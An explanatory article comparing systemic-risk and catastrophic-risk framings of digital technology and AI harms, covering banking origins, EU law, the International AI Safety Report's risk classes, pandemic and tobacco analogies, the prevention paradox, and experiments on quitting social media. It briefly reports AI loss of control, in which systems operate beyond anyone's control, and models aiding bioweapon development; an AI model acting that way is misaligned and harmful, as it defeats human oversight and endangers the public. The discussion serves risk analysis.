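# Systemic-Risk and Catastrophic-Risk Framings of the Harms of Digital Technology and AI

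## What systemic risk and catastrophic risk mean

Researchers and regulators use the terms systemic risk and catastrophic risk for large-scale dangers, including those of digital platforms and artificial intelligence. Systemic risk, a term from banking, is the risk that a whole system, rather than just one of its parts, breaks down or badly degrades. Catastrophic risk is the risk of an extremely severe event, such as an engineered pandemic. Each term has an associated framing, a way of describing a danger that selects its causes, its remedies and the people responsible. People who hold the systemic framing think that many small, spread-out harms of digital technology together threaten the working of society, and that governments should deal with them at that level. People who hold the catastrophic framing give priority to rare, extreme events.

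Suppose that a social media company tunes its recommendation feed to keep people scrolling, and this slightly worsens the mood of 50 million users. Hardly any of them would notice, and no doctor could trace one patient's low mood to the feed. But if the change tipped one user in two hundred into depression, 250,000 people would fall ill. These numbers are invented, and researchers dispute how strong the real effects are. Under the systemic framing, the cause is the feed's design and the advertising business that rewards it. The remedy is to change the design for everybody at once, and the company is responsible even if no single user could prove a case against it. Economists call such a harm an externality, because it falls on people other than those whose actions cause it.

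Now suppose that an AI model gives a would-be attacker the laboratory instructions he lacked, and he makes and releases a pathogen. This case is hypothetical too, but companies plan for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It is hard to assess how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds such people back. In the catastrophic framing, the cause is a dangerous capability within reach of a malicious person, and the remedy is to prevent the one event by testing models before release and blocking certain answers. The blame falls on the attacker and on the developer who made the capability available.

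Each case can be described as either a systemic or a catastrophic risk. A public health official might ask why the pathogen spread so far and find that hospitals were understaffed and the public no longer trusted official advice. Someone who worries mainly about catastrophes might take an interest in the feed if it had helped to destroy that trust.

### From bank runs to digital technology

A bank promises depositors their money on demand but lends most of it out for years at a time. If enough depositors lose confidence at once, the bank has to sell its loans at distressed prices, which can ruin it. The panic then spreads to other banks that seem to hold the same bad assets. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Defining Systemic Risk* (2009) describes this sequence. A Stanford paper, *Does Bank Regulation Retard or Contribute to Systemic Risk?*, distinguishes three routes to a collapse of the banking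 system: a large outside shock, a chain reaction among banks with ties to one another, and the failure of one bank that people take as evidence about the others. It also warns that guarantees and bailouts change the incentives of managers and depositors and can lead to more failures.

Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk, and Do Bank Regulators Retard or Contribute to It?*, compared warnings of systemic risk in banking to shouting "fire!" in a crowded theatre, except that nobody had clearly defined the term. Their own definition became one of the most cited: "the risk or probability of breakdowns in an entire system", as opposed to breakdowns in its parts. Schwarcz (2008), in *Systemic Risk*, focused on the chain of successive losses that an event sets off across institutions or markets. He argued that legal intervention is needed because each firm gains from its own risk-taking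 while all of them share the danger to the system, so no firm has enough reason to hold back. The same argument applies, with little change, to a company with an addictive feed.

After the crisis, the EU set up the European Systemic Risk Board to monitor financial stability. The 2010 regulation that created it defined systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the EU's internal market and the real economy. This sets a lower bar than Kaufman and Scott's definition, since a disruption is less severe than a breakdown, and it considers damage outside the financial system. Both changes make the term easier to apply in other fields. The economist John Taylor doubted that it worked even in finance. In *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*, he asked whether an official could use it to identify dangerous firms in advance, and found it as "vague and amorphous"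 as it was when Kaufman and Scott complained.

Meanwhile other writers had applied the term well beyond banks. Limn's *Systems at Risk as Risk to the System* describes a report, prompted by severe storms, the BSE cattle disease, blackouts and the attacks of 11 September 2001, that defines a systemic risk as one that affects "the systems on which society depends". Researchers in this tradition draw on the theory of complex systems. *Don't Call It a Failure* explains that in such a system, several causes and feedback loops can produce an impact larger than the event that started it. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes complex systems from complicated ones. An engineer can predict the behaviour of a complicated system such as a jet engine from its parts, but nobody can do that for a complex system such as an economy or an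 ecosystem.

Much of the reasoning about digital systems rests on three mechanisms from this literature.

- In a **cascade**, a failure passes from one part to the next, as when a bankrupt bank cannot repay the bank that lent to it.
- With a **common exposure**, the parts fail together without touching one another, because they all depend on the same thing. If hundreds of companies build their services on one language model, a flaw in the model reaches all of them.
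- **Tight coupling** means that the parts respond to one another so directly and quickly that a small disturbance runs through the system before anyone can step in. Trading programs that react to each other's prices are an example.

These problems also need different remedies. Barriers between the parts of a system contain a cascade, variety among suppliers reduces a common exposure, and delays and reserves loosen tight coupling.

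### Four criteria and four levels

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, apply this history to technology. EU platform law and AI law both use the term "systemic risk", but in different senses, and Hacker and colleagues object that people often assume they can recognize systemic risk without defining it. They compare definitions from finance, nuclear safety, climate research and complexity science and draw four criteria from them.

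The first criterion is the scale and scope of the expected damage, which must reach a large part of a system. The second is collective harm, a loss greater than the sum of what individuals suffer. For example, if a million people believe a false story and also stop agreeing on which sources deserve trust, courts and elections work less well, and that loss goes beyond the million individual mistakes. The third is possible irreversibility. Hacker and colleagues argue, for instance, that an apology or a model update cannot undo the effects of systematic exclusion. The fourth is complexity, meaning that connections between the parts of the system spread the harm in ways nobody can fully predict.

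In a case from Norway, ChatGPT falsely connected a man with the murder of children. This gravely wronged him, but in their view it may not count as a systemic risk as long as such cases stay exceptional. Invented facts become a systemic risk when so many circulate that people lose trust in information generally, including evidence presented in court.

The feed clearly meets the criterion of scale, but the second criterion is harder to meet. A quarter of a million cases of depression is an enormous harm, but it is still a sum of individual harms, and a defender of the systemic framing has to point to something further, such as schools or health services that work less well for everyone. The criteria are also loose, because Hacker and colleagues set no threshold for any of them. When they apply the criteria to large-scale discrimination, invented facts and the environmental effects of computing,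 all three qualify. They also report a more basic objection from Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, who argue that lawyers, engineers and social scientists can each identify systemic risks by legitimate methods and get incompatible answers, and that regulators have no principled way to reconcile those answers.

Hacker and colleagues also distinguish four levels at which AI and platforms can produce systemic risk.

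| Level | How the harm spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Many services depend on the same model or platform, so its errors reach all of them | Bias in a leading language model carries over into hiring, lending and content moderation |
| Several models | Models with similar data or designs fail in the same way or at the same time | Financial models follow one another and amplify market swings |
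| Model with platform | A platform spreads or reinforces what a model produces | The chatbot Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent, at scale, on the social network X |
| Model with institution | An authority builds a model into its decisions | Predictive policing turns old biases into decisions about where resources go |

A feed that learns from clicks and then influences later clicks belongs to the third level. The pathogen case doesn't fit well anywhere in the table. An attacker needs to use the model only once, and the harm then spreads from person to person whether or not the technology is widely adopted.

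### Global catastrophic and existential risk

Arnscheidt and colleagues define global catastrophic risk as the risk of a catastrophic loss of life and well-being on a global scale. Their rough benchmark is the death of at least a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people today. They count extinction, the global collapse of societies, and existential risk as narrower risks within this category.

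Existential risk is the hardest of these terms to define. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, whose writings did much to spread the term, include both human extinction and any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. It differs from global catastrophic risk in that humanity could not recover. A plague that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt over the following century. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might count as existential for Bostrom and Ord even if it killed far fewer people. Deciding which outcomes are as bad as extinction requires a value judgement, so Arnscheidt and colleagues avoid the term for most of their article.

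"Systemic" describes how damage comes about and "catastrophic" describes how great it is, so a risk can be both. The financial crisis was systemic but fell far short of a global catastrophe. An asteroid strike could cause a global catastrophe even though it originates entirely outside human society. Arnscheidt and colleagues point out that even then, the death toll would depend partly on how societies respond under stress. They argue that early work on global catastrophic risk focused on hazards such as asteroids and viruses and neglected the vulnerability of societies. In their view, nearly all global catastrophic risk passes through one interconnected system of trade, politics and culture.

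### Sudden failure and slow erosion

The opposition between the two framings depends on a second sense that "systemic" has taken on. In the first sense, which comes from finance, a systemic event is a sudden cascading failure. It happens at an identifiable time, and investigators can often trace the losses from one firm to the next. In the second sense, systemic harm is slow erosion. Trust, attention, skills or mental health decline a little each year across a population, without a sudden failure. Hacker and colleagues find both in AI, writing that its risks can cascade and cause sudden disruption, as financial risks do, and can also shape information and behaviour in ways that outlast any incident, as platform risks do.

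The two senses require different kinds of evidence. A cascade can be shown by tracing the links through which failure spreads, but showing erosion requires comparing a population with what it would have been without the technology, which is hard when nearly everyone uses it. Writers who switch between the two senses without saying so can make a slow and disputed harm seem better established by associating it with the 2008 financial crisis.

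Systemic and catastrophic risk are connected. The second definition in Pew's paper describes systemic risk as a shift from one equilibrium to a much worse one, which feedbacks then make hard to reverse. Arnscheidt and colleagues picture a system as a ball in a valley. Stabilising feedbacks roll it back after a push, and early theorists measured resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover, by the size of the valley. Erosion shrinks the valley while the ball hardly moves, until a push that was once harmless sends it over the edge. But a society can also keep eroding without ever tipping, and simply be worse off. The systemic framing of digital harm is mainly about erosion, so its defenders can object to the decline without predicting a collapse.

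### How one official report sorts the risks of AI

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel. The report's official classification divides the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, into three groups.

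- **Malicious use** takes in fraud and other crimes with AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions** cover unreliable systems and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.
- **Systemic risks** are those that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy. Only two appear: effects on the labour market and risks to human autonomy.

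They add that the classes are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Harms are sorted by source regardless of size, so a voice-clone scam and an engineered pathogen share a class. Unlike the other classes, the systemic class can include harms from a system that nobody has misused and that has not malfunctioned. For example, a diagnostic aid can work properly and still leave a clinician worse at spotting tumours after months of use. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite found a drop of about 6% in detection without the aid.

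The *International AI Safety Report* notes in a footnote that the EU's AI law uses "systemic" differently, for general-purpose models that pose risks of large-scale harm. The EU's code of practice for developers of such models lists weapons of mass destruction among its specified systemic risks, so using AI to make a pathogen weapon is a systemic risk under the code but malicious use in the report. The report does not cover recommendation feeds unless they run on general-purpose AI.

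The systemic class was larger in the 2025 edition. According to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), it also included the global divide in AI research, market concentration and single points of failure, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left broader concerns to other bodies such as the UN's scientific panel on AI. This removed single points of failure from the systemic class, although they were the item on the 2025 list closest to what bankers meant by "systemic". The 2026 edition added the slow erosion of autonomy to the class.

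The 2026 edition also covers some diffuse harms elsewhere, listing the loss of public trust in information under manipulation, within malicious use. Its chapter on risk management contains the argument Schwarcz made about banks, that companies have less incentive to spend money on preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Some researchers argue that many small losses of autonomy could accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they cross a threshold and set off wider damage, but Bengio and colleagues call these possibilities "highly speculative" and note that nobody yet has the methods to detect or measure such an effect.

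## Diffuse digital harms compared with pandemics

People who hold the systemic framing often compare diffuse digital harm to a pandemic. They point out that in both cases, one person's behaviour affects other people's risk, the danger to any one person may be small, and nobody can deal with the problem alone. Whether the comparison works depends partly on which harm the speaker has in mind, because people use the word "pandemic" for at least three different claims about technology.

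### Three claims behind one word

In the systemic framing, the pandemic comparison describes slow harm. People who call anxiety or distrust among platform users a pandemic mean that it has spread very widely and that treating people one at a time cannot keep up. The harm has no single starting event and develops while the platforms are working normally.

UN agencies use "digital pandemic" to mean nearly the opposite. In May 2026 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, published *When digital systems fail* (2026) with the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the Paris university Sciences Po. UNDRR defines a digital pandemic as a "large-scale, escalating failure of critical digital systems". The triggers are mostly physical. In one scenario from the UN press release *Digital risks* (2026), a severe solar storm disables satellites,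 disrupts navigation and destabilises power grids, and recovery takes months. In others, extreme heat overwhelms data centres or an earthquake cuts internet cables.

The damage then passes from one system to the next, as in a banking cascade. At a forum in July 2026, ITU reported that up to 89% of the digital disruptions caused by natural hazards come from these ripple effects, and that up to ten times as many people suffer as were exposed to the hazard itself. These figures are upper limits and do not describe a typical disruption. Submarine cables carry over 99% of international data traffic and have about 200 faults a year without any worldwide outage, which suggests that spare routes usually work. ITU recommends more spare capacity, backup power and offline procedures. These measures protect people from losing digital services, but the claim about slow harm is that using the services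 causes the damage.

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, made a third claim in May 2023. Its one-sentence statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". Signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement compares AI with pandemics only in seriousness, not in how harm spreads, and is too short to contain an argument. Historians can count past pandemics and estimate how often they occur, but there is no such record for extinction by AI, so the comparison ranks the risk without giving evidence of its probability.

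Evidence for one of these claims does not support the others. A solar storm that disabled satellites would not show that social media feeds cause depression, and neither finding would make extinction more likely. Only the claim about slow harm depends on the details of how a pandemic works.

### Spread through networks

An infection passes from person to person, and each new case can cause more. Platform use spreads in a similar way, since people join because their friends are there, but the harm mostly does not. A user who sleeps badly because of a feed does not pass her bad sleep to a friend, although she may draw the friend onto the platform, where he sees the same feed. Epidemiologists distinguish outbreaks that spread between people from those with a common source, such as a contaminated well, and a harmful feed is more like a common source.

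The argument over the word "infodemic" was about how information spreads. The political analyst David Rothkopf coined the word in 2003, during the SARS outbreak. The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted it in February 2020 to describe an excess of accurate and inaccurate information that made reliable guidance hard to find. Its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that fake news "spreads faster and more easily than this virus".

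Simon and Camargo (2024), in *Infodemic*, reject the comparison of misinformation to an epidemic. An epidemic has a well-defined cause, such as a virus that laboratories can sequence and trace to its origin, whereas rumours come from many unconnected people with different aims. People also choose what to read, believe and pass on, so seeing a false claim does not infect them with it. And a lot of information goes from one newspaper or account to millions of people at once, instead of passing from person to person. They accept that epidemiological models can help describe how information travels, but deny that this makes information behave like a virus.

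They also doubt that people were overwhelmed. In studies from several countries during the Covid-19 pandemic, many people had a fairly good idea of where to find reliable information and said that news media and health experts had helped them. An earlier article, *Are We Really Living in an 'Infodemic'?* (Camargo and Simon, 2021), named Brazil, India and the United States as exceptions. Much of this evidence is self-reported, and someone who trusts a bad source may also report coping well.

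The metaphor had practical consequences too. Camargo and Simon counted 18 governments that introduced measures against the "infodemic" by decree or emergency law between January and July 2020, some of which could stifle the press. In their longer study, *Autopsy of a metaphor* (2023), they argued that the term could contribute to state overreach. Officials who think of false claims as an infection may come to see censorship as a public health measure. These objections to treating messages as germs have less force against claims about design, such as the claim that endless scrolling reduces people's sleep, because those claims do not depend on contagion.

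### Costs that fall on other people

Someone who goes to work with an infection puts colleagues at risk. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested whether platform users also make others worse off. They ran online experiments on TikTok and Instagram in the summer of 2023 with more than 1,000 students at American colleges. The *American Economic Review* published the work in December 2025.

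The researchers first asked active users how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. If the researchers selected a student, a computer would draw an offer at random. A student whose minimum was below the offer would receive the whole offer for deactivating, and a student whose minimum was above it would keep the account. This encouraged honest answers, because exaggerating could only make a student miss an offer worth accepting. The average minimum was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. Economists would usually take this to show that the apps make their users considerably better off.

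The researchers then described a plan in which all participating students at the same university, including the person answering, would deactivate together. 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay for this to happen. Across all users, the average payment was $24 for TikTok and $6 for Instagram. Students who did not use the apps would pay more to have the others quit, an average of $65 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram.

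The answers differ because a student who quits alone misses what friends are doing on the app, but if everyone quits there is less to miss. Compared with the present situation, the average TikTok user values leaving alone at $55 less and leaving together at $24 more, so leaving alone is about $79 worse than leaving together. For Instagram the difference is $53. This loss exists only because other people use the app, so it is an externality. Bursztyn and colleagues call the situation a trap because many students use an app that they would prefer not to exist.

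To check whether the method itself produced negative values, they repeated it with navigation apps such as Google Maps. Students valued these positively even when everyone would have to give them up, but the value did fall, so some of the effect for social media may come from a general dislike of phones or technology companies. They also asked users who preferred a world without their platform why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the most common reason, given by 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of these TikTok users. A third of the TikTok group mentioned addiction, compared with 11% of the Instagram group.

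Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users approached agreed to take part, and those who refused may have valued the apps more. The joint deactivation never took place because the researchers did not recruit the required two-thirds of students at any university. On average, students in the Instagram experiment had estimated a 45% chance that it would happen. The Instagram result is also the weaker of the two. The median Instagram user still wanted about $10 to accept the joint plan, so the negative average comes from a minority who strongly wanted the plan.

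The experiment supports the idea that platform use harms others, but the harm differs from that of a disease. People can protect themselves from an infection by keeping away from those who have it, whereas students who kept away from the apps were harmed by being excluded. The experiment did not test whether either app damages mental health.

### The prevention paradox

Most people who catch a pandemic virus recover, but a small risk across a whole population can still kill a great many people. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose worked out what this means for prevention in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985), where he distinguished why one person falls ill from why an illness is common in one population and rare in another. In his example of Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 had a risk of only 0.7 per 1,000 births, against 13.1 for mothers aged 40 to 44. But the younger women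 had 78% of all births and 51% of the children with Down's syndrome.

A large number of people at small risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk. As a result, a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part, which Rose called the prevention paradox. Most people who wear a seat belt on a given day would have arrived safely without it.

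In a hypothetical population of ten million people, scores on a test of distress follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Anyone who scores at least two standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) above the mean counts as a case. That is 2.28% of people, or about 228,000 cases. If a change to a feed everyone uses raises every score by a tenth of a standard deviation, the same cut-off is only 1.9 standard deviations above the new mean. The share of people beyond it rises to 2.87%, or about 287,000 cases, about 60,000 more than before.

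On a test with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, each person's score has risen by one point. A bad night's sleep might have the same effect, so nobody would notice the change. Clinics would have to cure one in five cases to bring the total back down. Reversing the change to the feed would achieve the same reduction without diagnosing anyone. Rose called the first approach the high-risk strategy and the second the population strategy, and expected that many diseases would continue to need both for a long time.

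One assumption behind the example is that crossing the cut-off makes a person seriously worse off. All the new cases were just below it beforehand, and a person who moves from 1.95 to 2.05 standard deviations is hardly more distressed. If distress becomes disabling at about that point, 60,000 new cases is a fair description of the damage. Otherwise the figure makes ten million tiny changes look like 60,000 serious ones.

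The other assumption is that everyone's score rises equally. Suppose instead that the change raises the scores of only 5% of people, who were typical beforehand, by two standard deviations. The average still rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, but half of these 500,000 people are now cases, and the total goes up by nearly 240,000, four times the increase when everyone's score rises equally. The people affected would notice, and finding and helping them might be a better policy than changing the feed for everybody. A study that reports only an average effect cannot distinguish this concentrated harm from a diffuse one.

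Researchers have to establish whether the paradox holds for each condition. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* gives alcohol as a case where it does, because moderate drinkers are so numerous that they account for most of the disease burden. Even where it holds, governments often prefer to help individuals. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* calls this an "individualising pull" and explains that measures for people at high risk attract support because they focus on those who seem most likely to benefit.

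Rose's argument also applies to conditions that do not spread from person to person. He drew many of his examples from heart disease and high blood pressure, which develop over decades. In the distress example, the shift adds 60,000 cases once, whereas cases in an uncontrolled epidemic can double within days. The prevention paradox is a good reason to treat digital harm as a public-health problem, but it suggests a problem more like high blood pressure than Covid-19.

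### Late detection and the call for a crisis discipline

A virus can infect thousands of people before anyone identifies it, but once laboratories have sequenced it, a test can show who is infected. No such test shows whether a platform has harmed someone, so researchers have to compare groups of people. A simple study needs about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation at the usual level of statistical significance. It also needs a group that was not exposed. Rose observed that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because only people's susceptibility would differ. Similarly, 94% of the students whom Bursztyn and colleagues recruited for their Instagram experiment were active users. Researchers can still compare heavy users with light users, or places that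 got a platform at different times, but they dispute how large the effects on health and democracy are.

Some scientists think governments should not wait for this dispute to end. In *Stewardship of global collective behavior* (2021), the biologist Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues argued that the study of collective behaviour should become a "crisis discipline", like medicine, conservation and climate science. The biologist Michael Soulé had used the term in the 1980s for fields such as conservation biology, in which people must act before they know all the facts.

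They begin by arguing that people evolved to solve local problems by talking in small groups, but now communicate easily across the world through networks whose effects are poorly understood. Bak-Coleman complained in the University of Washington's *Communication technology study of collective behavior must be crisis discipline researchers argue* (2021) that people had adopted this technology "without a theory of what will happen". He and his colleagues wanted scientists to give policymakers and regulators usable advice. According to Tech Policy Press' *Study of social media collective behavior should be a crisis discipline*, they also asked researchers and social media executives to take a Hippocratic oath to do no harm.

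Cheong and Jones agreed with the diagnosis but objected in a letter that the article offered no solution anyone could act on immediately. In *Reply to Cheong and Jones*, Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom (2021) repeated the call for researchers from many fields to work together. They argued that companies had developed the present technology largely to keep people online, and that an information system organised around selling advertisements would not promote sustainability, equity or global health. Their argument is a good reason to expect some harm, but it does not show how much.

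If the effects are poorly understood, they may also be milder than Bak-Coleman and colleagues fear, and hasty measures can cause harm. Rose described a WHO trial in which the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 each year. He concluded that adding a new protective measure requires stronger evidence of safety than removing an unnatural exposure. By that test, a regulator would need less proof to switch off endless scrolling than to have software scan teenagers' messages for signs of distress. According to *Combating Disease Mongering*, people accepted Rose's main argument but lost sight of his warnings.

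### Collective remedies and herd immunity

Vaccination is the standard example of a remedy that works collectively. R is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If a share p of the population becomes immune, each case infects only R × (1 − p) others. The epidemic shrinks once this number falls below 1, which happens when p exceeds 1 − 1/R. This threshold is two-thirds of the population for a disease with an R of 3, and about 93% for measles, which has an R of around 15. Above the threshold, even people who cannot have the vaccine gain protection, because an outbreak near them soon dies out.

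For platforms, the equivalent would be a share of people whose departure caused the rest to leave. The idea has some basis, since researchers apply epidemic mathematics to behaviour. *Kindness as a public health action*, for instance, proposes a "network multiplier" for kindness by analogy with R. Platforms also need a critical mass of users, and many have collapsed after losing it.

Bursztyn and colleagues asked users how much they would need to be paid to quit an app if the researchers were also paying all the other participating students at their university to leave. Compared with quitting alone, the average fell from $55 to $39 for TikTok and from $47 to $37 for Instagram, so an app does become less attractive when fellow students leave. But about 70% of users on each platform still wanted money to quit, so the departures would not have set off a general exit, at least while the rest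 of the world stayed on the app.

Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that a way to leave together would be enough to free students from the trap. They suggest that it may be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by using the app whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if nobody used it. After a joint exit, each student would be tempted to go back. Herd immunity, by contrast, lasts as long as people stay immune, without anyone having to resist a temptation. A policy for a joint exit from a platform would therefore need a rule or some other commitment to keep the exit in place.

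### Tobacco, pollution and climate change

Critics of the pandemic comparison can point out that digital harms involve no pathogen and that platforms, unlike viruses, have benefits. Many people enjoy TikTok, and 92% of its users in the experiment would not give it up alone without payment. The harm is also chronic, so rules for platforms might have to last for decades, whereas governments can justify emergency powers in a pandemic because they expect it to end.

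| Comparison | What does the harm | Does it pass between people? | Benefit to the user | Time until harm appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | A virus or other pathogen | Yes | None | Days or weeks |
| Tobacco | Smoke and nicotine | Only the habit does | Pleasure, relief from craving | Mostly decades |
| Air pollution | Particles and gases | No | Cheap energy and transport | Hours to decades |
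| Climate change | Greenhouse gases | No | Cheap energy and transport | Decades |
| Platform use | No single agent | Joining does, the harm mostly does not | Contact, news, entertainment | Disputed |

Tobacco is the closest match for a harmful feed. In both cases, a company designs a product, earns more when people use it more, and leaves others to bear the consequences. Smoking also depends on social norms, so quitting becomes easier when fewer people smoke. Population-wide measures have a good record of reducing such harms. *Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities?* lists smoke-free public places in Scotland, Ireland and Italy among the national policies that reduced risk, along with Denmark's ban on industrial trans fats.

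The evidence on tobacco is much stronger, however. Rose noted that the early studies of lung cancer had about equal numbers of smokers and non-smokers, which made the effect easy to see. Few studies of young people and social media could find so many non-users. Unlike cigarettes, platforms also carry news, friendships and political speech, so a government that discourages their use may also restrict what people can say and hear.

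Pollution is a better comparison where the harm falls on people who do not use the product. Many people who breathe a factory's smoke never buy its goods, and staying indoors is a poor remedy, so governments limit emissions at the source. But inspectors can measure the particles in the air, and there is no equivalent measurement for false or divisive content. Eadon and Wood, in *Combating contamination and contagion*, argue that phrases such as "information pollution" and "digital wildfires" bring in assumptions just as "infodemic" does. "Wildfire", for example, implies quick spread and immediate danger. In their view, using either kind of metaphor uncritically rewards speed and uniformity in research and discourages careful inquiry.

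Climate change has the same structure as Bursztyn and colleagues' trap, since each person gains by emitting and everyone loses when all do. It also shows how scientists can advise governments about a slow danger while research continues, and proposals for an international scientific panel on digital technology rely on this precedent. In the Santa Fe Institute's version of the announcement, Bak-Coleman said that there was far less time to sort out social systems than to act on the climate. Climate scientists, though, had a physical theory of how carbon dioxide warms the planet long before they could measure the warming, and nobody has a comparable theory of what platforms do to societies. Platforms are easier to change quickly, because a few companies run the largest ones and each can alter its feed for all users within days, while replacing the world's power stations takes decades.

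## How well the diffuse harms of digital technology are established

Whether a government should make platforms change their feeds depends on how much harm the feeds cause. The systemic framing applies only if the small harms are real and together matter to a whole society. Researchers have looked for harm to mental health, to public knowledge and democracy, and to the skills and independence of people who rely on AI. Research on mental health goes back more than a decade and includes large trials, while research on chatbots is only a few years old.

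### Paying people to quit

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment so far on quitting social media. Before the American presidential election of 2020, the researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off their platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only. Because everyone had agreed to quit for a while, people in both groups saw themselves as part of a quitting study. This made it less likely that one group would report feeling better just to please the researchers.

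Participants then reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. On an index of the three answers, the Facebook group scored 0.060 standard deviations better than its comparison group, and the Instagram group scored 0.041 better. The Instagram result is less secure because it missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance, once they corrected for the chance that some of their 61 planned outcomes would look significant by luck.

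An improvement of 0.060 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. It is a little over a fifth of the average effect of psychological interventions, which Allcott and colleagues put at 0.27. Instagram users spent all the time they gained on other apps, and Facebook users spent most of it there. The trial therefore mainly compared Facebook and Instagram with other uses of the phone, and it provides little evidence about life without one. It included nobody under 18. The Instagram effect seemed to come from women under 25, which fits the common worry about girls, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

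Smaller trials have produced larger effects. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026), a chapter of the 2026 World Happiness Report, relies on a review that pooled 32 trials with 5,544 participants. People who cut down improved by 0.19 standard deviations on depression and 0.28 on anxiety. These trials averaged about 170 people each, and small trials are more likely to be published when they show a large effect. Participants also knew whether they had cut down, which could have influenced the results. However, many of them were students, who may be more sensitive to social media than the adults in the Facebook trial, and this could also explain the larger effects.

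Chris Ferguson pooled 27 studies of social media use and found an average effect size of 0.088, with a confidence interval that included zero. Haidt and Rausch reply that he combined very short breaks from social media, which make people irritable through withdrawal, with longer ones. When other researchers split his data, breaks of under a week worsened mental health by 0.175 and longer ones improved it by 0.156. The withdrawal explanation is plausible, but researchers who split data after seeing the overall result can do so in many ways, and some of those will support their view by chance.

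Whether such effects are large depends on what they do across a whole population. Haidt and Rausch's chapter in the World Happiness Report uses a well-being scale with a mean near 51 and a standard deviation near 7, on which a score below 41 indicates probable depression. About 7.7% of people would score below 41. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 standard deviations, the average effect on well-being in the 32 trials, that share would drop to about 5.0%, so depression would fall by roughly a third. The same calculation with the Facebook trial's 0.060 gives 6.8%, a fall of about a ninth, which would still be a lot of people. Both calculations, like the earlier distress example, assume that everyone gains equally.

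### The dispute over teenagers

Haidt and Rausch argue that social media is not reasonably safe for children and adolescents (the "product safety question") and that its spread in the early 2010s was a substantial cause of the rise in mental illness among young people in many Western countries (the "historical trends question"). They admit that the second claim is harder to prove. The psychologist Jean Twenge has also argued, since 2017, that social media contributed to the decline in young people's mental health. Their best-known critics, the psychologists Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, think that Haidt and his allies claim more than the evidence can support.

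Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts that heavy users have worse mental health on average. Among 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who used social media for five or more hours a day were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who used it for less than an hour. For girls the ratio was 2.65, compared with 1.22 for poverty. But a review of 226 studies found a correlation of only 0.01 between social media use and overall well-being. Haidt and Rausch object that this average mixes depression with things like social well-being, and that the same review found correlations of 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety. A correlation of 0.13 means that differences in use account for less than 2% of the variation in depression, but the risk could still be much higher for a minority of very heavy users.

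Odgers, writing in *Nature*, argued that the link runs the other way, with "young people who already have mental-health problems" using "such platforms more often". Studies that follow the same teenagers over time might show which comes first. Haidt and Rausch cite one of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, in which heavy use predicted later symptoms, and they argue that the three studies Odgers cited do not support her claim. They concede that some studies find effects in both directions. A change such as a family breakup or a new school could also raise both use and distress, and a cohort study would then show use coming first even though it was not the cause. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to data from their own experiment, the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions.

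Economists have compared places that got fast internet earlier with places that got it later. In Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, mental health worsened where broadband arrived, especially among young women and girls. Facebook reached American colleges one by one from 2004, and symptoms of mental illness rose on each campus after it arrived. Such studies can capture effects on a whole community, which experiments cannot easily do. But broadband also brings games, shopping and new jobs, and one American study of 2000 to 2008 found that suicides fell as broadband spread, probably because the local economy improved. The college findings may not apply to current social media, since Facebook had no news feed in 2004.

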